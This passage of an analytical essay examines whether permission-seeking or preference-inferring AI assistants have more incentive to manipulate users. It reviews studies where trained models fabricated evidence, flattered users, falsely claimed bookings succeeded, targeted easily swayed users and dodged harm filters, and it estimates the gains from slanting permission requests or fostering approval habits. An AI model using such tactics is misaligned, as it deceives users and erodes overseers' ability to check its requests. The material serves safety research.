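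Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make assistance games practical by training an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. Working with a simulated human, the assistant placed about a quarter of the structure and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When players removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones.

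This is good evidence that the planning problem is solvable, which many researchers had doubted. But the training program could compare every block with a blueprint of the finished house, and no such blueprint exists for what Dana wants. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a substitute in which one model plays a user with a written task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. Fooling the simulated user would not increase the assistant's reward, because the judge would still rate the task as unfinished. The assistant could still gain by fooling the judge, and it would learn to complete the written tasks, which may leave out things that real users care about.

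*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for a person and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run the pair achieves at least about 63% of the best possible joint result, and the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. The algorithms assume that the assistant sees the true reward after each round. They also assume that the person's preferences change only on a schedule fixed in advance, so they don't cover an assistant that changes those preferences itself.

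A different reply is that an agent can accept correction without being unsure what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent and its overseer, but the agent doesn't learn the person's reward function. It also cites a 2025 framework by Nayebi that puts the agent's goals in strict order of priority and provably satisfies criteria for accepting correction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. *The Veto Variable* reports alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training could make deference stable.

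These proposals could make an agent obey refusals more reliably than uncertainty alone would. But an assistant that respects every refusal can still gain by wording its requests so that Dana rarely refuses, unless its score falls when she approves something bad for her.

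## What trained models do when rewarded for belief change or user approval

Developers can reward a model when a listener changes their mind or a user clicks thumbs-up, as a proxy for benefit to that person. Several experiments show what models learn from such rewards. None trained an agent to get a person's permission for a real action, so applying the results to Dana's assistant takes some judgment.

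Most of the experiments found flattery or deception, both of which can raise a model's score without changing the person's preferences. Flattery, which researchers usually call *sycophancy*, means agreeing with someone or praising them when the facts don't justify it. A person's preferences have really changed only if they come to want something different and would still want it if they knew all the facts.

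### Models trained to win over a juror

Wei and colleagues trained their persuasive models on records of criminal trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror, who couldn't see the list. The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror reported a probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The reward didn't depend on whether the arguments were true.

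The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The neutral juror started 50% sure of guilt and the stubborn juror 10% sure. Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's certainty of guilt by an average of 49 percentage points and the larger model by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%.

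A separate model checked the transcripts for 42 persuasion techniques. The researchers classed 11 of these as misaligned, including threats, false information and telling the juror what to believe. Training increased the number of different misaligned techniques per game by more than 25% and the number of fabricated claims more than fourfold. The models gave the stubborn juror more false information than the neutral one, and fabrications with the stubborn juror rose from about one per game to more than six. For example, in a theft trial held no later than 1913, one trained prosecutor invented surveillance video from a public house.

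The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't been trained on, a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. In a check of 30 transcripts, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the automated audit's verdicts.

Wei and colleagues compared techniques across 8,800 transcripts, adjusting for the strength of the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresenting evidence, giving false information and dictating the juror's belief were among the techniques most strongly associated with a larger shift. Some honest techniques, such as logical argument, were also associated with large shifts. The reward didn't depend on whether a technique was honest, so training could favor whichever techniques were easiest to find, which may explain why the models turned to fabrication.

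Some of the fabrications seem to have been mistakes rather than lies, made because the models failed to notice that a claim had no support. When the researchers showed the models fabricated claims and asked whether they were true, later versions of each model accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions did. The models also made more errors when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own. A reward for Dana's approval would encourage such mistakes as well as lies.

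Of the training experiments, this one comes closest to the pressure to secure a grant. Like an assistant that earns points for completed bookings, the prosecutor was rewarded for moving a listener from no toward yes, regardless of the listener's interests. But the prosecutor earned more for every increase in belief, whereas a grant is all or nothing, so Dana's assistant gains nothing by exaggerating if she would already approve a booking. The prompt also gave the prosecutor an openly partisan role, although it asked for honesty. The most important difference is that the juror was told any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Dana could check the hotel's website, so inventing facts would probably gain her assistant less.

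In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried a milder form of the same optimization on real people. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would shift a person's stated opinion. In some conditions, the persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

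This selection made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale of agreement, and commercial ones about 0.6 points more persuasive. One small open model shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The effects are much smaller than with the simulated juror, though people probably hold their political opinions more firmly than a juror holds a first guess about a stranger. The persuading model also didn't learn from the reward, so the method could only select from replies it was already likely to write.

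Models can influence an approver even without training that rewards belief change or user approval. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied three settings where one model asked another to approve a flawed proposal. Instructing the first model to deceive raised approval by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion, but the runs with these instructions also gave the approver more chances to say yes.

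### Models trained on thumbs-up

A preference-inferring assistant is more likely to learn from Dana's ratings than from her verdict on a single proposal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of what a model can learn from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to write more like the best-rated conversations and less like the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

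They built four environments:

| Environment | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking help | Apparent success; the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see that | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage it |
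| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same thing happened with other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The booking environment closely resembles the case of Dana's assistant. In one reply, the assistant tried to steer a user away from a booking by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user's wishes hadn't changed, but the rating no longer measured whether the assistant had fulfilled them. The conversations were only two turns long, so they ended before a user could discover at the airport that they had no ticket. A rating given after Dana's planned trip would expose a false claim of success,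 but it might not expose an assistant that had talked her out of going.

In the therapy and political environments, the model learned flattery. In the advice environment, it came closer to changing the person, because it influenced what users did and this improved their later ratings. The same kind of path, through the person to a later reward, makes user tampering possible. But the model changed a decision by withholding facts, which is different from changing a taste. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because their simulated users always had a good experience if they took the risk.

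Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran a version of the therapy environment in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from background information and encouraged harmful behavior only with them, while treating everyone else appropriately. An assistant trained on feedback from thousands of managers could similarly learn to slant only the messages it sends to those who never check the details, and its average behavior would look fine.

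Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The models almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when the researchers chose cases where that was hard to argue. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this finding doesn't settle whether the models intended to manipulate anyone. But it suggests that a developer who reads the reasoning may find a well-meaning explanation for a harmful policy.

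### Attempts to stop it during training

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data. In the therapy environment this made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also used a stronger model to judge conversations and discard harmful ones before training, which helped in some environments. In the booking environment, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was less likely to recognize as harmful.

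Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, their scores didn't differ. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores, but the harmful behavior in the therapy environment continued, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the model was getting safer.

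Wei and colleagues also had trouble with fixes that left the reward unchanged. Listing the forbidden techniques in the prompt initially reduced their use by 6% in one model and 14% in the other, but the effect faded during training. In some cases, the model's reasoning identified a technique as forbidden, but its argument still used it. After being trained to recognize fabricated claims, the models did so almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned techniques as before.

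Changing the reward worked better. When the prosecutor lost 0.3 points for each misaligned technique, its use of these techniques fell by more than half over 200 steps. But its persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. It also relied on an auditor that could check each claim against a complete list of the evidence. Such a list is easier to provide for an old court case than for everything an assistant might say about a hotel.

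### Feedback from real people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and training data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

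Pre-launch tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. That response was a poor check, because flattery can raise approval in a trial as it does in training.

This is the clearest public case of a deployed model becoming more sycophantic after a developer trained it on user approval. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation provisional. It also doesn't show that users' preferences changed.

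Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, isolated the effect of ratings better. They trained versions of a small Llama model on ratings that people around the world had given to chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to the trained versions and the original without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained versions. An automated grader rated the trained versions about half a point more sycophantic than the original on a scale from 1 to 10, and 0.63 points more inclined to act like a friend.

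Participants rewarded sycophancy, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the replies. But ratings rose about twice as much with a one-point increase in how specific and concrete a reply was as with a one-point increase in sycophancy. Training on real ratings therefore made the models usefully specific and mildly flattering, but produced nothing like the extreme behavior in the therapy environment. One reason may be that Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old ratings, so their models couldn't try new ways of pleasing people and learn from the response. The models of Williams and colleagues could, because they were trained in repeated rounds.

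*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people prefer agreement in three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. The measure was how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 points in votes from a public chatbot comparison site, and 1.5 points in a set designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and people often preferred agreement in cases where the user was right.

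Some cases are more worrying than these averages suggest. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference rose to 23.4 points on the public site but was slightly negative in the set designed for diversity. What a model learns from human feedback therefore depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that knowing about a person may be enough to make an assistant flatter them more. Placing a user's profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. A preference-inferring assistant needs a profile of Dana to do its job, so it could become more sycophantic as it learns about her, even if its objective gives it no incentive to flatter her.

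Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in actual use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or take over personal decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe form, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

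The assistant most often risked distorting users' beliefs by confirming what they already thought, for example that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. It rarely fabricated claims outright. Users usually asked for the confirmation and then built on it, so in the typical case the assistant flattered users and left them with false beliefs.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which a user had clearly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when a user had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgments in a way that didn't fit their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Collecting ratings later, after people have seen the consequences, would therefore correct some of the bias,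 but not for users who never discover that they were wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of system that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had the model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering, so using the preference model didn't protect users, though it was less biased than the raw ratings.

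The conversations can't show whether training on approval caused any of this behavior, and each one covers only a small part of a person's life. Most of the flagged conversations show only a risk of harm. But the ratings show that a developer who rewarded thumbs-up alone would, on average, reward the conversations most likely to mislead people.

### Have anyone's preferences changed?

These studies offer little evidence that a model has learned to change what real people want. Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to showing a lasting effect. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its immediate effect on their opinions remained. But they measured agreement with political statements, and someone who changes their mind about a policy because of new information, true or false, may still care about the same things as before.

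Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that preferences are stable. In 2025, 92% of their participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. This is only mildly reassuring, because people may endorse their own earlier words, and their stated views about AI could stay the same while their tastes in news or hotels shift.

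Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in their main sample of a user making a value judgment that conflicted with the user's own values. They could detect such a case only if the user recognized the conflict and said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed gradual change.

The polarizing recommender described earlier is a clearer example of a system learning to change preferences for later reward, but its simulated users' preferences changed according to a rule the designers had written. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which should have made such strategies more rewarding. Harmful behavior didn't increase much, but they blamed this on their training method, which was very unstable. A proper test would measure people's preferences over months, compare them with a control group's, and use a system trained on rewards from the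 whole period.

### What simulated people leave uncertain

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a language model can stand in for a person. They had GPT-4o play each participant, using the participant's demographic details and written preferences. As a group, the simulated participants ranked the four models in the study almost exactly as the real ones did. They were much worse at predicting individual choices:

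| Who made the choice | How often it matched the participant's favorite |
| --- | --- |
| Random guess | 25% |
| Simulated participant who held its own conversations | 32% |
| Simulated participant who read the real conversations | 40% |
| The same participant, judging by their own ratings | 69% |

The simulated participants also talked about different topics than real people did, resembled each other more, and were more influenced by the order in which the models appeared. They rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, but valued friendliness less when they held their own conversations.

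A simulation may therefore be good enough to show that a reward favors flattery on average, but it is much less useful for estimating how many people a model could exploit, or who they are. The researchers chose the 2% used in the therapy environment, and nobody knows the true figure for any product.

Simulated people could make the problem look worse or milder than it is. A real juror might ask to see the evidence, and a real customer might complain or stop using the product, which would reduce the reward for deception. But real people also get tired, lonely or attached to an assistant in ways that a short prompt doesn't capture. Wei and colleagues' figure of six fabrications per game shouldn't be read as a forecast for Dana's assistant.

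Williams and colleagues say that running their experiment with real users would be very costly and could be unethical, because it would require repeatedly deploying models that might be learning to harm those users. They point instead to a study with human annotators that found similar but milder effects. Models trained on the annotators' feedback learned to convince them that wrong answers were right.

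## Comparing the strength and spread of the two incentives

A builder choosing between the two versions of Dana's assistant would want to know which has more to gain from manipulating her. None of the training experiments compared the two, and a causal diagram doesn't show the size of an incentive. But the builder can make a rough estimate from a few numbers, which they have to measure or guess.

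### Estimating the two gains

For a permission-seeking agent, the gain from slanting its requests is

number of requests × rise in the chance of a yes × value of a yes − costs.

For a preference-inferring agent, the gain from shifting a person's preferences is

remaining steps in the horizon × gain per step − one-off cost of the shift.

Both formulas count points in the agent's own objective, not Dana's losses.

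This example again uses invented figures, over a horizon of 100 days. Slanting a request raises the chance that Dana says yes from 0.6 to 0.8, and a yes is worth 10 points to the permission-seeking assistant, so each slanted request gains it 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average. The preference-inferring assistant can shift Dana's tastes toward the hotel chain it can book most easily. It loses 6 points at the start from poor ratings and then gains 0.5 points a day, so it recovers this loss after 12 days and has a net gain of 100 × 0.5 − 6 = 44 points by the end.

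| Requests in 100 days | Gain from slanting them all | Same, with a 5% risk of losing 20 each time | Gain from shifting Dana's tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 44 |
| 22 | 44 | 22 | 44 |
| 44 | 88 | 44 | 44 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 44 |

The two gains are equal at 22 requests. The third column adds a 5% chance that Dana catches the slant, in which case the assistant loses 20 points, perhaps because she turns down its next few proposals. The expected loss is 1 point per request, which halves the gain, so the two gains are now equal at 44 requests.

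So neither design has the stronger incentive in general. Dana's assistant would have to propose a large booking every four or five days to gain as much from slanting its requests as the version that infers her preferences could gain from shifting her tastes. A coding agent that asks for permission dozens of times a day would reach the same total gain in a morning, if each request offered the same gain. The time horizon matters just as much. Over ten days, shifting Dana's tastes would lose the assistant 1 point, while a single slanted request would still gain it 2.

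### Assumptions that could reverse the result

The calculation with a 5% risk assumes that Dana is as easy to sway after she catches and punishes the assistant as she was before. Suppose instead that once she catches it, she checks every later request herself, so slanting never works again. The assistant would send 20 slanted requests on average before that happened, each with a net gain of 1 point. Its expected total from slanting could never exceed 20 points, however many requests it made, which is less than the 44 points from shifting her tastes.

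The shift might not last either. In the British study of political persuasion, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained after a month. If Dana's new taste faded at that rate, the gain over 100 days would fall from 44 points to about 10, which is what five slanted requests would gain, unless the assistant kept renewing the shift. The attempt might also fail outright. It would gain 50 points if it worked and lose 6 either way, so it is worth making only if it works more than 12% of the time.

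The timing of rewards probably favors slanting too. An agent is rewarded for a slanted request as soon as Dana answers, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error has to connect a poor rating in the first week with better ones much later. Williams and colleagues found that training was very unstable over even ten steps.

Doubling every reward in an assistant's objective would double its gain from manipulation without changing its best policy, so comparing 44 points in one objective with 44 in another means little unless a point is worth the same in both. One solution is to compare each gain with what the assistant would earn honestly. Twenty-two honest requests earn 22 × 6 = 132 points, so slanting adds a third. If the preference-inferring assistant earns 5 points a day honestly, for a total of 500, shifting Dana's tastes adds about 9%. By that measure, slanting has the stronger incentive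 at 22 requests, and I expect it to be easier to learn in training despite the ordinary variation in scores.

### How often people already say yes

Manipulation can raise an agent's chance of getting permission by no more than the share of requests that people would otherwise refuse, and some published refusal rates are low. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

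People are more selective in other settings. In Yan's simulated day, participants who decided on each action separately allowed 94% of the actions their task required and 40% of those that went beyond it. Their approval of the extra actions varied, with 88% letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it post publicly that they were traveling.

Using Dana's value of 10 points for a yes, these rates put a ceiling on what slanting could gain:

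| Who decides, and on what | Share approved | Most a slanted request could gain | Requests needed to gain 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code users, all prompts (August 2026) | 97% | 0.3 | 147 |
| Claude Code users, all prompts (the 93% figure) | 93% | 0.7 | 63 |
| Anthropic's paid testers, a dangerous command | 86% | 1.4 | 33 |
| Well-informed Dana, large bookings | 60% | 4 | 11 |
| Yan's participants, actions beyond the task | 40% | 6 | 8 |

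The top two rows should be read with care because they pool all kinds of prompts, and the few refusals may occur on the very commands where an agent has the most to gain. A builder should therefore estimate the rate separately for requests that a well-informed person would refuse.

The most the assistant could gain by manipulating Dana can be low simply because she refuses few bad bookings. Suppose she approves every good booking and refuses a share *r* of the bad ones. Her refusals save her 0.4 × 20 × *r* = 8*r* points per proposal, and the assistant loses 0.4 × 10 × *r* = 4*r*. The most it could gain by manipulating her is therefore always half of what her refusals are worth to her. If she is as lax as Anthropic's testers, the assistant's possible gain falls from 4 points to about 0.5, and the value of her refusals falls from 8 to about 1.1.

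An agent gains little by manipulating an approver who would nearly always say yes anyway, but that approver also provides little protection. A clearer request form helps Dana spot bad bookings, so it also increases what the assistant could gain by misleading her. The form is still worth having, but the builder should expect the assistant to have more incentive to fill it in misleadingly.

### Localized and diffuse pressure

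Two equally strong incentives to manipulate can differ in how easily people can detect the manipulation and repair its effects. *Localized pressure* is an incentive to manipulate that acts at identifiable moments, such as when an agent asks for permission. *Diffuse pressure* is an incentive to manipulate that is spread over many ordinary interactions.

| | Localized: a slanted request | Diffuse: a gradual shift in tastes |
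| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it acts | At the moment of asking | In every recommendation, booking and rating |
| What record it leaves | A message, a time and an answer | A long series of choices that each look reasonable |
| Who can notice | Dana, or anyone who compares the message with the terms | Mainly someone who compares many users over time |
| How far the harm reaches | Usually one decision | Every later decision that depends on the taste |
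| Whether anyone can undo it | Sometimes, by cancelling or by correcting a false belief | With difficulty, since the old taste may be unknown |

The main practical advantage of localized pressure is the record, provided that somebody keeps it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs of what their agents had done. But even a complete log of requests can mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If the assistant splits a block of 20 rooms into four bookings, the fourth request looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the other three.

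People also can't always tell when they are being misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than the others did, and came away with more trust in AI. Dana might likewise give her highest rating to the message that misled her.

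In the same experiments, later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which is more encouraging about repair. Someone who learns that Dana misunderstood the cancellation terms can probably correct her, although the money may already be gone. A changed taste is harder to correct because it may not rest on a false belief. Once Dana likes the chain, she rates the assistant's choices highly, so the usual evidence of a problem disappears. Trying to restore her old tastes would also be another attempt to change her preferences, and she might reasonably object.

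Localized pressure can sometimes do more harm than diffuse pressure. A single grant of permission can authorize a large transfer or an irreversible deletion, while a slow drift toward one hotel chain may do Dana very little harm. Localized pressure is easier to find, but someone has to find it before the action does its damage.

### When agreeing becomes a habit

Permission pressure can also become diffuse if the agent can influence how readily Dana agrees in general. Suppose the assistant spends the first week sending only proposals that she is sure to like, and forgoes 6 points by holding back the doubtful ones. She gets used to saying yes, and her approval rate rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for every later request. If that adds an average of 2 points per request, the assistant breaks even after three requests and is 22 × 2 − 6 = 38 points ahead after 22.

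This is the same formula as for shifting preferences, except that requests replace days and Dana's habit of agreeing replaces her taste in hotels. The log of requests no longer helps much, because the change is in how carefully she reads the messages, and every message could still be complete and honest.

There is some evidence that such habits form. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

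Reviewers may have approved more changes because the agents got better. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't rule this out, but they favor habit as the explanation because comments dropped. Some of the extra approvals may also come from overwork. The median time reviewers took to get to a change rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, which suggests a growing backlog.

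In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

Some users then stop deciding case by case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports it examined, and attributes the habit to prompts that are too frequent and tell users too little. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approve everything in about 20% of their sessions, and that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. *Reframing LLM Agent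 Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that choosing "always allow" relieves fatigue but silently expands what the agent can do.

People seem to drift toward agreement on their own, and these studies don't show an agent encouraging this. An agent trained over a short horizon would have no reason to. But an agent whose objective counts months of bookings gains from the drift, and training could reward any behavior that speeds it up.

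### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The estimate of 44 points assumes that an assistant can change Dana's tastes quite easily through ordinary use. The best available test of influence over a period of ordinary use found a much weaker effect, though it measured political opinions rather than tastes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), released in November, covers 3,160 registered voters from three US states who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks.

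After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups for another eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

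Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one (0.034 versus 0.36 standard deviations).

Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The covert chatbot raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. But more exposure didn't seem to increase persuasion. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert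 chatbot's mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

The users were slightly aware of what was happening. On five-point scales, they rated the covert chatbot 0.13 points higher than the ordinary one for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias, and they were a little less willing to keep using it. Differences that small can be detected in an average over about 2,000 people, but a single user could hardly be confident of detecting them in one chatbot.

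If covert influence on Dana's tastes were also a tenth as strong as the example assumes, the assistant would gain 0.05 points a day from it, or 5 over the 100 days. That is less than the 6 points it would lose, so it would have no incentive to influence her tastes.

I am wary of applying the result that directly. The researchers gave the chatbot restrained instructions, whereas an agent trained on reward can try many tactics and keep the ones that work. The chatbot also had to wait for a conversation about money or jobs, while Dana's assistant chooses a hotel for every trip. And people may come to like a hotel chain by staying at its hotels, without anyone arguing for it, so we may learn little about how easily tastes change from people's resistance to arguments about economic policy.

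The open conversation is an equally loose match for a permission request. It lasted longer than most requests do, and changing a survey answer has no consequences for the respondent. Its effect is close to the 20-point rise assumed for Dana only by coincidence. Velez and colleagues measured the effect immediately and didn't test whether it lasted. That matters little for a grant of permission, which needs only one moment of agreement, but it matters a great deal for a shift in preferences.

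Open persuasion can also get people to give money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. Their advantage over expert persuaders seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An agent confined to a one-line permission prompt would lose most of that advantage, but one that can chat with Dana before she answers would keep it.

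Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. In politics, part of the reason is plausibly that AI has few opportunities to persuade people. But a permission-seeking agent creates an opportunity each time it asks, and Dana has to respond before the booking can go ahead.

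## Removing the incentive to shift preferences

The preference-inferring version of Dana's assistant can gain from changing her tastes because its causal diagram contains this path:

booking → Dana's later tastes → her later ratings → the assistant's score

The assistant's bookings will affect Dana's tastes whatever the builder does. But the builder decides how training calculates the score, and can leave out whatever the assistant gains by changing her tastes. The published remedies differ in which arrow in the causal diagram they remove and in what Dana loses as a result.

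### A fixed model of the original preferences

In 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed one way to stop Dana's later tastes from affecting the score. The builder fits a model of her preferences early, freezes it, and scores each trip by the rating the model predicts instead of the rating she gives.

In the earlier example where Dana gets used to a hotel chain, steering her toward it raised the assistant's total over 40 trips from 280 to 296. A frozen model of her original tastes keeps predicting a rating of 4 for the chain, so the same strategy would score only 160.

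The remedy works only if Dana's tastes can't affect the score some other way. Suppose the assistant gets the predicted rating only for trips that she doesn't cancel. If she comes to like the chain, she cancels fewer chain trips, so the assistant still gains from the change in her tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes the general point that leaving a variable out of the reward function isn't enough if that variable affects something else the function counts.

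The main drawback is that the model becomes outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics without the recommender's influence. A system with an outdated model would still rarely recommend political content, and so would serve the user poorly. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found a similar problem in assistants that store notes about their users. A single saved note such as "keep it brief" led assistants to omit critical information from later answers, usually without telling the user.

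A fixed model also preserves any influence that came before it. In every episode of the same experiments, two of the five models took a line planted by someone else and saved it as the user's own preference. When their memory was neutral, two models never picked an option for the user without mentioning the trade-off, but they did so in 80–95% of answers after a preference was planted.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a benchmark for telling real changes in preference from corrupted memory, counts only the user's statements as evidence of preferences, not the assistant's. That rule protects against some planted text but not against influence that has already changed the user's preferences. If a year of bookings has led Dana to like the chain, she will say so in her own words. Models that learn from many people's judgments have a related weakness. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their preference model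 sometimes chose disempowering replies because people tend to favor them in the short term.

Refitting the model every few months would keep it current. But if the assistant's objective counts scores after the next refit, the assistant can gain by changing Dana's tastes beforehand.

### How fixed preferences lock in

Even an assistant that ignores future refits can trap someone in the preferences they had when the builder fitted the model. Carroll and colleagues show this in their 2024 paper on changing preferences with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories in his natural state but wants more of them once an AI system has influenced him.

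If the builder fits the model to natural Bob, the system does best by leaving him alone, but if the builder fits it to influenced Bob, the system does best by showing him conspiracy theories at every step. Even if he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would keep showing them and influence him again. Refitting the model may not help, because influenced Bob would say that he wants to stay as he is.

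A system that serves someone's original preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximizes his original preferences encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because a poet's life still scores highly under his original preferences.

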